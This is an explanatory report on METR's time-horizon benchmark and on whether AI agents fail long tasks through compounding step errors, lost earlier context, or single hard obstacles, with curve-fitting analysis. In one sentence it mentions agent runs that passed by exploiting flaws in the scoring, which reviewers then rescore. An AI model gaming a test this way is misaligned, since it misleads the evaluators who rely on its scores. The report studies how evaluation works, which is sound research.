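# Do long-task benchmarks for AI agents measure reliability at each step, or the ability to use earlier work?

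## Why can an agent fail a long task?

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop, using tools and reading the results. A language model alone only takes in and produces text, so software called a scaffold supplies its tools (such as a web browser or a command line), its memory and the loop it runs in. On each pass, the model reads a description of the current situation and picks an action. The scaffold then carries out the action and returns the result as text. The coding tools Claude Code and Codex are scaffolds.

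The model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A long job may generate far more than that in commands, error messages and file contents. The scaffold then has to drop the older material, summarise it, or store it where the model can look it up.

A step is one unit of work in a task, such as a calculation, an edit or a tool call. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that books flights. For each flight in the search results, the agent checks the times, the baggage allowance and the airline's reviews. It then applies any discounts and chooses a flight based on cost and travel time. At each step, the agent fetches information and combines it with what it has gathered so far.

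Long-task benchmarks give agents work that would take a person minutes, hours or days, and score whether they finish it. One of the best known comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and consists mostly of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than one long task, because a thousand people could do them side by side.

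*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring an agent by its time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which a fitted curve predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave METR's latest measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

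An agent can fail a long task because small errors add up over many steps, because it lacks something it needs from its earlier work, or because the task includes something it couldn't do even in a short task. Pass rates and time horizons don't show which of these caused a failure, and *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that most benchmarks report little beyond success rates.

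### Errors that add up

Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability p, that a mistake at one step has no bearing on the chance of a mistake at the next, and that any mistake ruins the whole task. Its chance of finishing a task of n steps is then p multiplied by itself n times:

success = p^n

Even an agent that gets 99% of its steps right has only about a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task, and about a 37% chance of finishing a 100-step task.

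If p is an agent's accuracy at each step, solving p^n = s gives n = ln(s)/ln(p), the number of steps at which its success rate falls to s. Sinha and colleagues use this relation to argue that short tests can hide progress. An agent with 99.9% accuracy falls to 50% success at about 693 steps. It scores less than one percentage point higher than a 99% agent on a single-step test, but it can handle tasks ten times as long. At accuracies this high, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length an agent can handle, so scores on short tasks may seem to level off while the feasible length keeps growing.

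The p in the formula is the agent's stepwise reliability, the chance that it gets a step right when it has everything the step needs. Sinha and colleagues present the constant, independent p as a simplification and do not rely on it in their experiments. A failed test or an error message often exposes a mistake while the agent can still fix it, so only the mistakes it doesn't fix should count against p.

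Errors can also depend on one another. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes a chain in which a wrong retrieval at one step leads the agent to invoke the wrong skill at the next, which changes its later decisions. In a database example from Wang and colleagues, an agent builds an intermediate table but leaves out the filter that excludes deleted records. All the later analyses use that table, so their results are too high even if the agent runs every later query correctly. This is still a failure of stepwise reliability, because the agent had what it needed to build the table correctly and made a mistake.

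### Dependence on earlier work

In many tasks, later steps need what earlier steps produced or revealed. The extent of this need is the task's accumulated-state dependence. It is close to zero for a pile of unrelated invoices and very high for METR's debugging example. An agent that is highly reliable at each step can still fail a task with high dependence, either because it lacks the earlier results or because it learned nothing from producing them.

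Retention means keeping earlier results available and finding them when a later step needs them. It can fail because the information is lost. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, an agent scrolls through a list of contributors to a software project until the history outgrows the context window and the contribution counts from the top of the list drop out. Retention can also fail when the information is still in the context but the agent doesn't use it. For example, a user tells an agent never to touch the payments schema of a database, and much later, during a clean-up, the agent proposes dropping an index on the payments tables.

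Such failures can make up a sizeable share of the total. In the failure analysis of *Long-Horizon Embodied Decision-Making via Multimodal Memory Compression* (2026), which studies agents navigating an environment, losing track of their position or of the regions they had explored accounted for 21% of errors. Getting stuck and going back over explored areas accounted for another 13%. Accuracy rose by 17% as the available history grew from nothing to 10 turns, but began to decline beyond 15 turns, possibly because the extra material was mostly distraction. This suggests that agents need to find the relevant parts of their history as well as store it.

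Learning within a task means doing later work better because of experience from earlier work. An agent could keep a perfect record of the first nine bugs it fixed and still be as slow and clumsy with the tenth as with the first. Sinha and colleagues remark that people usually improve at a job with practice. *Continual Learning in Transition* lists tracking state and accumulating experience as separate requirements for a long-running agent.

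The remedies probably differ too. A well-kept notes file might be enough to fix retention. To learn, the agent would also have to draw something general from the notes and apply it to a case that looks different. Some failures are hard to classify, though. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in the game Minecraft that has learned to craft wood and stone tools but then fails at iron ones, because it does not reuse earlier knowledge that is still in its context. They class this as forgetting, but it could equally be a failure to learn if making iron tools requires adapting the earlier recipes and not just looking them up.

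### A single obstacle

An agent may also fail because one part of the task is too hard for it. A security exercise might require a piece of cryptography that the agent cannot work out, however early or late it comes. Wang and colleagues mention an agent that spends 50 actions on a simple task because it keeps failing at the same sub-task. They regard this as failing a short task repeatedly, so they define a task's length as the fewest actions needed to complete it. Finding and buying a pair of wireless headphones under $200, for example, has a length of eight.

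METR's results for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, provide some evidence of obstacles of this kind. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If the agent had an independent 50% chance of succeeding on each run, it would fail all six on about one task in 64. The failures were therefore concentrated in particular tasks far more than random slips at a uniform rate would explain.

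Six straight failures on a task do not show that it contained a single step the agent could never complete. The agent might instead succeed one time in twenty because the task has unusually many steps that are easy to get wrong, and at that rate it would still fail six times in a row about three times in four.

Obstacles can also make success rates fall as tasks get longer, in a pattern that looks just like accumulating error. A longer task is more likely to include something the agent cannot do, so even an agent that never slips will succeed less often. Running the same task several times gives a partial check, because an agent that only slips occasionally should succeed on some attempts, while an obstacle makes every attempt fail.

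In practice, these causes overlap. Wang and colleagues sorted the failures from a collection of more than 3,100 runs into seven categories, and they allow a single run to fall into several. An agent may seem to plan badly because it has stopped taking a constraint into account. In that case, they suggest, tracking constraints explicitly would help more than training on more examples of planning.

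### Two agents with the same score

An invented example shows how little one pass rate reveals. All the figures in it are illustrative calculations, not measured results.

Suppose agent A makes an error on 1% of steps, at random, and any error makes the task fail. It then completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99^100). Agent B never makes an error when it has its inputs, but in its 100-step task it needs a figure at step 97 that it noted at step 3, and it loses that figure in 63% of runs. B therefore also succeeds about 37% of the time, and a benchmark made up of such tasks would rank the two agents as equals.

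If the task doubles to 200 steps but still needs only that one figure, A's success rate falls to about 13%, while B's stays at 37%. If the task ends after its first 50 steps, A's success rate rises to about 60%, and B succeeds every time because it never needs the figure.

Testing at a second length helps identify the cause of failure only if you know how the longer task depends on its earlier parts. Suppose the extra 100 steps introduce a second figure, which B loses as often as the first. B's success rate becomes 0.37 × 0.37, or about 14%, and the two agents are again nearly impossible to tell apart. One pass rate at one length cannot identify the cause either, because a third agent that never slips or loses anything would also score 37% at 100 steps if 63% of the tasks contained something it could not do.

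This matters for predicting how much work AI will do unaided, because forecasters often start from the trend in time horizons. Cotra (2026) describes one such forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and Cotra used past doubling times to reach a median guess of 24 hours for the end of the year. By early March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. Multiplying task length by the same factor may also be a larger gain at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found the jump from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

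The cause of failure affects what a given horizon implies about work outside the benchmark, though knowing it would not have told Cotra how fast the trend would run. On a job of 1,000 steps, A has almost no chance of finishing in one go. It needs either a much lower error rate or someone to check the work in short stretches. B's chances depend on how the steps rely on earlier work. If the job still depends on one early figure, B finishes 37% of the time, and a better notes file could raise that to 100% without changing the model. If each day's work builds on the day before, B could do worse than A.

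METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, so that a new hire or a freelancer could do them, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with an existing code base. If agents fail mainly through random slips, a time horizon measured on self-contained tasks might carry over to such work fairly well, but it would overstate what agents can do in a real job if their main problem is using earlier work.

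In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. The models would fall short if they used earlier context poorly, but also if they lacked some kind of judgment even on short tasks.

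## What does METR's time horizon measure?

METR starts with a record of which tasks an agent passed and failed. It converts that record into a length of time using human timings, a scoring rule and a fitted curve, each of which limits what the final number can show about why agents fail.

### From tasks to a curve

The original suite of 170 tasks came from three sources. METR wrote the shortest 66 itself and calls them software atomic actions, or SWAA. Each is a single step that takes a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people between a minute and about 30 hours. The last seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems that each take about eight hours. In the examples given in *Measuring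 AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, looking up a fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing graphics-processor code that makes a trading program 30 times faster takes eight hours.

METR then timed skilled professionals on the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. They made more than 800 attempts, which took a total of 2,529 hours. On HCAST and RE-Bench, 272 of their 558 attempts failed. METR excludes failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than the ordinary mean is. Where METR has no usable timings, it uses an expert's estimate of the time. By Fithian's count, it did this for 29% of the 228 tasks in the version of the suite it introduced in January 2026.

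To test AI agents, METR uses a separate set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold for each model. It then runs the model six times on every task in the main suite, with limits on time and on how much text the model may produce. A program scores each run. For tasks that allow partial scores, METR sets a passing threshold. Reviewers also look for runs that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and rescore them.

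Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

- p is the predicted chance that the agent passes a task.
- t is the time the task takes a person.
- h is the agent's 50% time horizon.
- β is the steepness of the curve, meaning how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

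With base-2 logarithms, task length doubles each time log t increases by 1. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero, so p is 50%.

The original paper found that 80% time horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which implies a β of about 0.6. For example, if an agent had that β and a 50% horizon of two hours, the curve would predict that it passes about 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

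The curve has only two adjustable numbers, h and β, so results at one end affect the estimate at the other. An agent that improves on very long tasks can flatten its curve and so get a shorter 80% horizon, as METR acknowledges in a note by one of the original paper's main authors. Other possible curves imply different things about how errors arise.

The t in the formula measures human time, whereas the n in the earlier formula p^n counts an agent's steps. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do, partly because they take fewer actions. For example, an agent may write a whole program in one step, while a person would spend an hour making small edits. A task that takes people twice as long therefore does not necessarily have twice as many steps at which the agent could make a mistake.

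### Dependence within a task

METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as one long task. The same rule excludes searching for needles in a 10-million-word haystack, since many people could each search a part of it. If every task in the suite met this standard, the long ones would all have high accumulated-state dependence. But the standard is a design goal, and METR reports how long its tasks take people but not how much the later steps of each task depend on the earlier ones.

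The closest measure of how much a task depends on earlier work is METR's messiness score. For the original paper, METR rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 factors that tend to set real work apart from benchmark tasks, such as limited resources, novel situations and an environment that changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. A changing environment may well force an agent to keep track of what has happened, but a high score could equally come from features that make every step harder from the start.

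The example tasks suggest that dependence on earlier work varies a good deal. The SWAA tasks have none, because they have only one step. In one HCAST family, the agent creates crosswords, and each new word has to fit the letters already in place. Each step depends heavily on earlier ones, but the agent has to remember little because the grid shows all the earlier work. Much programming is similar, since the agent can reopen the file that holds the code written so far. But the file usually doesn't record which fixes failed or why, and METR's debugging example depends on that history. An agent that is poor at remembering failed attempts could still pass many eight-hour tasks like the crossword one, and its time horizon would not reflect this weakness.

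### Knowledge from before the task

Everyone who attempts a METR task starts without prior context. An experienced employee would normally know things that the instructions leave out. The maintainer of a software package, for instance, may guess the cause of a bug from earlier bugs, find it quickly because the code is familiar, and know whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

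Knowing the code already saves a lot of time. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers on some of METR's internal coding jobs. At those ratios, a job that takes a contractor ten hours would take a maintainer between 33 minutes and two hours. Under METR's method, it would count as a ten-hour task, because the method includes the time a newcomer spends learning the code.

The tasks may still require a lot of knowledge gained during the work. Someone eight hours into a debugging task may need a test result from the second hour. So the suite can require an agent to retain information, and perhaps to learn, within a task, but it does not test whether the agent can use what it learned in an earlier task.

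METR also had no tasks in which an agent and a person exchange several messages, although most human projects that last for months involve collaboration. According to the same note, it is unclear what a three-year time horizon would mean. The agent might be able to replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole job alone, and results on the suite can't distinguish between the two.

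### Tasks that always fail

A 50% success rate could mean that an agent can do half the tasks of a given length, or that it has a 50% chance on each one. GPT-5 fell in between. It always passed about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never passed another third, and sometimes passed the rest.

Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-5's true success rates in the three groups were 100%, 0% and 50%. Two-thirds of its failed runs would then come from tasks it never passes, and random errors at a uniform rate could explain only the other third.

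An agent may fail a task repeatedly because it fails to retain the same information each time, even if it has the skills the task requires. For example, if a scaffold always cuts off the same long test report, the agent won't see the full report in any of its six runs.

The proportions may be different for later models and longer tasks. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 attempted 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. According to Cotra, it solved four reliably and ten inconsistently, and never solved the other five. Nineteen tasks are too few to establish a trend, but inconsistency seems to have been a larger part of the problem here than it was for GPT-5 near its horizon. Occasional errors over many steps would produce this inconsistency, and so would sometimes overlooking a needed note.

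METR's logistic fit does not account for such patterns. In its simplest form, it assumes that all runs are independent once the task's length is known. Fithian calls this assumption "certainly wrong" but adds that the fitted curve could still be about right. Fithian prefers a model in which each task has its own difficulty and repeated runs by the same AI on the same task may tend to succeed or fail together.

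### Results up to November 2026

The figures from 2025 are now out of date. The table gives one leading model from each of four rounds of measurement, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where the source gives them.

| Date | Task suite | Model | 50% time horizon | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes | about 7 months (from 2019) | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* |
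| January 2026 | 228 tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) | 4.3 months (from 2023) | METR |
| March 2026 | 228 tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours (5.3 to 66 hours) | – | Cotra |
| November 2026 | updated suite with longer tasks | GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | about 3.6 months | Faisal |

The rows are not fully comparable because METR changed its tasks in January 2026, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53 others. These changes raised GPT-5's estimated horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR also moved to new software for running the tests, but found that this accounted for a relatively small share of the differences. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

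By May 2026 METR was warning that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added a second set of tasks. Newsroom America, in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), describes the new tasks as more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Faisal also cites a time horizon of a working week for GPT-6 Astra, taken from the news site The Information, but gives no confidence interval for it. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was already more than twelve times the lower end, so the GPT-6 Astra figure is best read as a rough indication of scale.

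Models did worse on the tasks that needed judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. METR still saw some progress, rating Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

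That last result is evidence about the causes of failure. Designing an evaluation takes many steps, so a poor design could come from a bad initial idea, an accumulation of small errors or a forgotten requirement. Rating an argument normally means reading it and giving a verdict. The agent has little earlier work to forget and few chances to accumulate errors, so a poor rating probably reflects weak judgment about the argument itself. METR (2026) had already used a task of this type in September 2026, when it tested Opus 5.5 before its release. One of the five tasks drew on a dataset of conceptual arguments with ratings. Another was a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible.

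### Criticisms and METR's replies

One complaint is that the suite has too few long tasks. Only 14 of the original 170 would take a person eight hours or more. The January 2026 version had 31, but METR had timed people on just five of them and estimated the times for the rest. The extra tasks lowered the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. METR replies that the paper mainly aimed to measure the long-run trend, for which the exact horizon of any one model matters little. That is a fair defence of the trend, but it is less helpful for explaining why agents fail, since dependence on earlier work ought to matter most in long tasks.

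Critics also question the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less stable:

- Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%.
- Taking failed human attempts into account lengthened them by 28% to 47%.
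- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR's note already addresses the point about failed attempts. It says that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, and that using the same convention throughout mattered most. It also reports a concern from Tom Cunningham, the author's colleague at METR. Most of the longest tasks have no human timings, so if METR consistently overestimates or underestimates their length, it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler similarly suggests that the doubling time could be wrong if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, a possibility the available data cannot settle.

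Some people would prefer a stricter standard than 50%, and METR agrees that certain jobs are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. But measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero. This limitation matters for this report's question because the difference between an agent that gets 99% of steps right and one that gets 99.9% right matters most where people need very high reliability.

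The broadest objection is that the tasks are unlike real work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on tasks that its employees give them than on METR's original suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the gap. At 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from METR's results are an estimated 33 times as long as those for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. However, Naam inferred the METR figures from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than measuring them directly. Even if the gap is that large, its cause is unclear. The company tasks may have needed knowledge of existing code and earlier decisions, or they may have had vaguer goals.

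METR largely accepts that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs. In follow-up work, it found that agents perform substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole than when a program checks it, which is the usual method. METR also notes that AI companies train their models heavily on problems that a computer can mark. Any benchmark that a computer can mark will therefore tend to overstate the models' ability, unless its tasks are more realistic than the ones used in training. However, the original paper found a similar rate of progress on its messier and cleaner tasks, though it did not rule out slower progress on the full range of software engineering work.

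### Why longer tasks are harder

METR's study of other fields shows that task length affects agents differently from field to field. Time horizons in maths were fairly similar to those in software, but they were 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use, where an agent works from what is on the screen. METR attributes this partly to poor perception. An agent that misreads a button will fail early even if its memory is good.

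In that study, the result for video was different, because questions about longer videos were not much harder for models than questions about short ones. A question about an hour of footage may depend on a single scene, so a longer video adds material without adding many steps. When length has so little effect on difficulty, β is close to zero and a time horizon means very little. Suppose a model's success rate at some length rises from 50% to 55%. With a β of 0.6, its horizon grows by about a quarter, but with a β of 0.05, it becomes 16 times as long.

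So a larger amount of material is not always enough to make a task harder, and something else must come with length in METR's software tasks. At least five hypotheses would fit the curve:

- Longer tasks have more steps, and so more chances for the agent to slip.
- They are more likely to contain something the agent cannot do at all.
- Their later steps need more of the earlier results, which agents lose or overlook.
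- People get better at a long task as they work on it, and agents improve less.
- The longer tasks are a different kind of work, with harder steps from the very beginning.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use. This explanation fits the first two hypotheses most easily, although to adapt to a mistake, an agent must also notice what has just gone wrong and use that information.

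The last hypothesis is hard to dismiss, given how METR built the suite. The shortest tasks include picking a file name from a list, and the longest include writing specialised code for a graphics processor. Most programmers would find the first ten minutes of writing that code harder than the whole file-name task. The curve therefore seldom compares shorter and longer versions of the same job. Task families such as the crosswords, which come in more than one size, are the closest the suite gets to such a comparison.

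## Does the fall in success on longer tasks reveal a constant error rate?

METR's curves plot success against the time each task takes a person, not the number of steps at which an agent could go wrong. Their shape might still hint at why success falls on longer tasks. If agents make errors at a constant rate, success should fall exponentially as tasks get longer. If mistakes lead to more mistakes, or if agents struggle to keep track of a growing amount of earlier work, they should do worse on long tasks than an exponential curve predicts. If they learn as they work, they should do better than it predicts.

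### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the steady-rate curve as an explanation of METR's results. It comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. The key quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far. If the hazard rate is constant, success falls exponentially:

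S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here S(t) is the chance that an agent completes a task that takes a person time t, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The horizon then works like a radioactive half-life. An agent with a one-hour horizon completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

This is the earlier formula p^n in different units, assuming every hour of human work contains the same number of steps. Ord likewise treats a long task as a chain of subtasks, which can differ in length, and the agent fails the task if it fails any of them. On this model, a 60-minute task is as risky as six 10-minute tasks, or as one 20-minute task and forty one-minute tasks. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would therefore have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

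Ord found that the exponential curve fitted the results in METR's original paper about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. If the exponential curve is right, an agent's 80% horizon should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon, since ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The typical ratio in METR's paper was nearer 0.2, which is a worse match.

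Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. But even a perfect fit would not show that agents failed by getting individual steps wrong. An agent that never miscalculated, but had the same chance each hour of losing a result it needed, would produce the same curve.

People's success rates did not fall as a constant hazard would predict. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard would put them at about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but they still succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures. The paper also gave a more mundane explanation, that METR had pooled people of different abilities, which by itself makes a success curve fall more slowly.

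The constant-hazard exponential curve has since fitted results on a different kind of task fairly well. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) used 50 problems from Project Euler, a website of maths problems that people usually solve by writing a program. It measured each problem's length by the times of the five fastest human solvers, sorted the problems into six groups by length, and fitted the curve to each model's average success in each group. The median R² across 22 models was 0.92, where 1 is a perfect fit. R² was 0.994 for GPT-5.4 but only 0.472 for GPT-5.1.

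The analysis has only six points per model, and it excludes any group in which a model solved nothing. Many Project Euler problems depend on finding the right mathematical idea and don't much resemble a long chain of subtasks. If an exponential curve also fits the results on these problems, a good fit is weak evidence that agents fail because a task is a long chain of subtasks.

### Many small risks or one hard part

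A rival explanation needs no accumulation of errors at all. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* starts from the idea that a longer task is more likely to contain one particularly hard subtask, and supposes that success depends on that subtask alone. In its toy model, each task draws a number of random values in proportion to its length, n_T, and each AI model draws a number that reflects its ability, n_M. The AI model succeeds if its highest value beats the task's highest. Every value is equally likely to be the highest of all, so the chance of success is:

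n_M / (n_M + n_T)

This is METR's logistic curve with its steepness fixed in advance. In the base-2 form given earlier, β should be about 0.69 for every AI model. The values fitted to METR's original data ranged from 0.49 to 0.78, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.70. Most were a little under 0.69, which errors in METR's task lengths could explain, because such errors flatten the curve.

The post accepts that neither model is right as it stands. The constant-hazard model leaves out an agent's ability to recover from small errors, and the hardest-subtask model leaves out failures on easier subtasks. Ord replied that the constant hazard was a first approximation, a null hypothesis that he expected another model to beat. METR's data barely distinguish the two curves, so comparing them reveals little about why agents fail.

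### A hazard that seems to fall

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change with task length. Written so that h is still the 50% horizon, it is:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. The hazard rises if k is above 1, as it does for an ageing machine, and falls if k is below 1. With a k of 0.6, for example, the hazard drops by about 24% each time the task length doubles.

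Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* describes them as clustered around 0.6, with people at about 0.37. Newer models had much the same k as older ones. They improved through a change in the curve's other parameter, which lowered the hazard by the same factor at every task length and so lengthened h. This agrees with Ord's 2025 observation that METR's 50% and 80% horizons were doubling at almost the same rate (every 212 and 213 days).

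The value of k has little effect on the success rate near the 50% horizon but a very large effect far from it. The table shows the success rate each curve implies at four task lengths. These are illustrative calculations from the formulas, not measured results.

| Curve | One-tenth of the 50% horizon | The 50% horizon | Twice the horizon | Ten times the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 93% | 50% | 25% | 0.1% |
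| Hardest subtask | 91% | 50% | 33% | 9% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 84% | 50% | 35% | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 | 74% | 50% | 41% | 20% |

Tasks ten times as long as an agent's horizon would best distinguish the curves, because at that length a constant hazard means almost certain failure and a k of 0.37 means success one time in five. METR's suite had no tasks long enough to do this for strong agents. A five-hour horizon would require 50-hour tasks, and as of March 2026 none in the suite was longer than 30 hours.

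A low k is bad news for short tasks. Take an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours. If its hazard is constant, it should succeed 99% of the time on tasks of up to about nine minutes. If k is 0.6, the limit is about 31 seconds. (These figures are also illustrative.)

Hamilton's analysis changed Ord's mind because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A closer fit alone would not have been enough, since a curve with an extra parameter can always fit at least as well as one without it. In February 2026 Ord wrote that AI agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate".

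Ord was still puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. An unusually low k would produce this pattern, but the model's estimated k was about the same as other models', and its other parameter was the one that resembled the human value. It was also unclear to Ord why k should be so much lower for people than for AI agents. METR's logistic curve fitted the data slightly better than the Weibull did, and the two give very different estimates at high reliability, with the 99% horizon a twentieth as long under the Weibull. Ord slightly preferred the Weibull because it seemed more plausible in advance, but concluded that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

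### Easy tasks mixed with hard ones

Hamilton's curve and METR's each compare the success rate on one set of tasks with the success rate on a different set that takes people longer. They can't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it works on a task, because nobody followed an agent through a task to see when it failed. The title of Ord's second post makes it sound as if this happens, since it describes the hazard as declining "as a task goes on".

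An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that half the tasks at every length have a hazard of 0.1 per hour of human time, and the other half have a hazard of 2 per hour. Each task's hazard is constant throughout, so the chance of completing a t-hour task with hazard r is e^(−rt).

- On one-hour tasks, the agent completes 90% of the safer half and 14% of the riskier half, or 52.0% overall.
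- On two-hour tasks, it completes 82% of the safer half and 2% of the riskier half, or 41.9% overall.

If every task had the same constant hazard, a 52.0% success rate at one hour would mean 27% at two. The pooled rate at two hours is 41.9%, so the hazard appears to fall, although it doesn't fall for any task in the example. The pooled hazard is −ln(0.520) = 0.65 for the first hour and −ln(0.419/0.520) = 0.22 for the second. A Weibull curve through the two success rates would have a k of about 0.41, close to the human figure.

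The hazard appears to fall because attempts on the riskier tasks tend to fail earlier. Of the attempts that get through the first hour, 87% are on the safer tasks. An agent that has not failed after an hour has better prospects than it had at the start, but only because its task is probably one of the safer ones.

Ord had pointed out in a footnote to the 2025 paper that every task could have a constant hazard even if the aggregate did not. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved more generally that a mixture of tasks, each with a constant hazard, can produce any Weibull curve with a k of 1 or less, as well as METR's logistic curve unless it is unusually steep. In one of Zhao's simulations, the hazard was constant within each task but varied between tasks, and the fitted k was 0.53.

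The mixture could even hide a rising hazard. If tasks differ only in the overall level of their hazard, the fitted k is a lower limit on the k within each task. A fitted value of 0.6 is therefore consistent with agents getting better as they work, staying the same, or making more errors the further they go.

The tasks in the suite seem to be mixed in this way, as METR's all-or-nothing results for GPT-5 on many of them suggested. In their reanalysis of 228 tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs by one AI system on one task all had the same result 83% of the time. The figure would be about 60% if human time alone determined the chance of success and every run were independent.

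Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a model in which each task has its own difficulty as well as its length. A sizeable proportion of the tasks were as hard for AI as a typical task 22 times as long. In reply, a statistician who works with METR pointed out that some of this spread may come from errors in the figures for how long tasks take humans, and disputed Moss's estimates of 80% horizons, which were far shorter than METR's. However, one of the original paper's authors agreed that tasks taking humans the same time differ in difficulty.

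### Which curve predicts best?

In March 2026 METR tried about a dozen ways of fitting its data, including logistic and Weibull curves and several methods that assume no particular shape. To compare them, it left out one family of tasks at a time, applied each method to the rest, and checked how well each one predicted results on the omitted family. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every AI model did best, but the Weibull and most of the other logistic curves were close behind.

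Letting each model have its own steepness made the predictions slightly worse, which suggests that the estimated differences in steepness are largely noise. Individual estimates of k may also be largely noise, which could partly explain Ord's puzzle about Opus 4.5.

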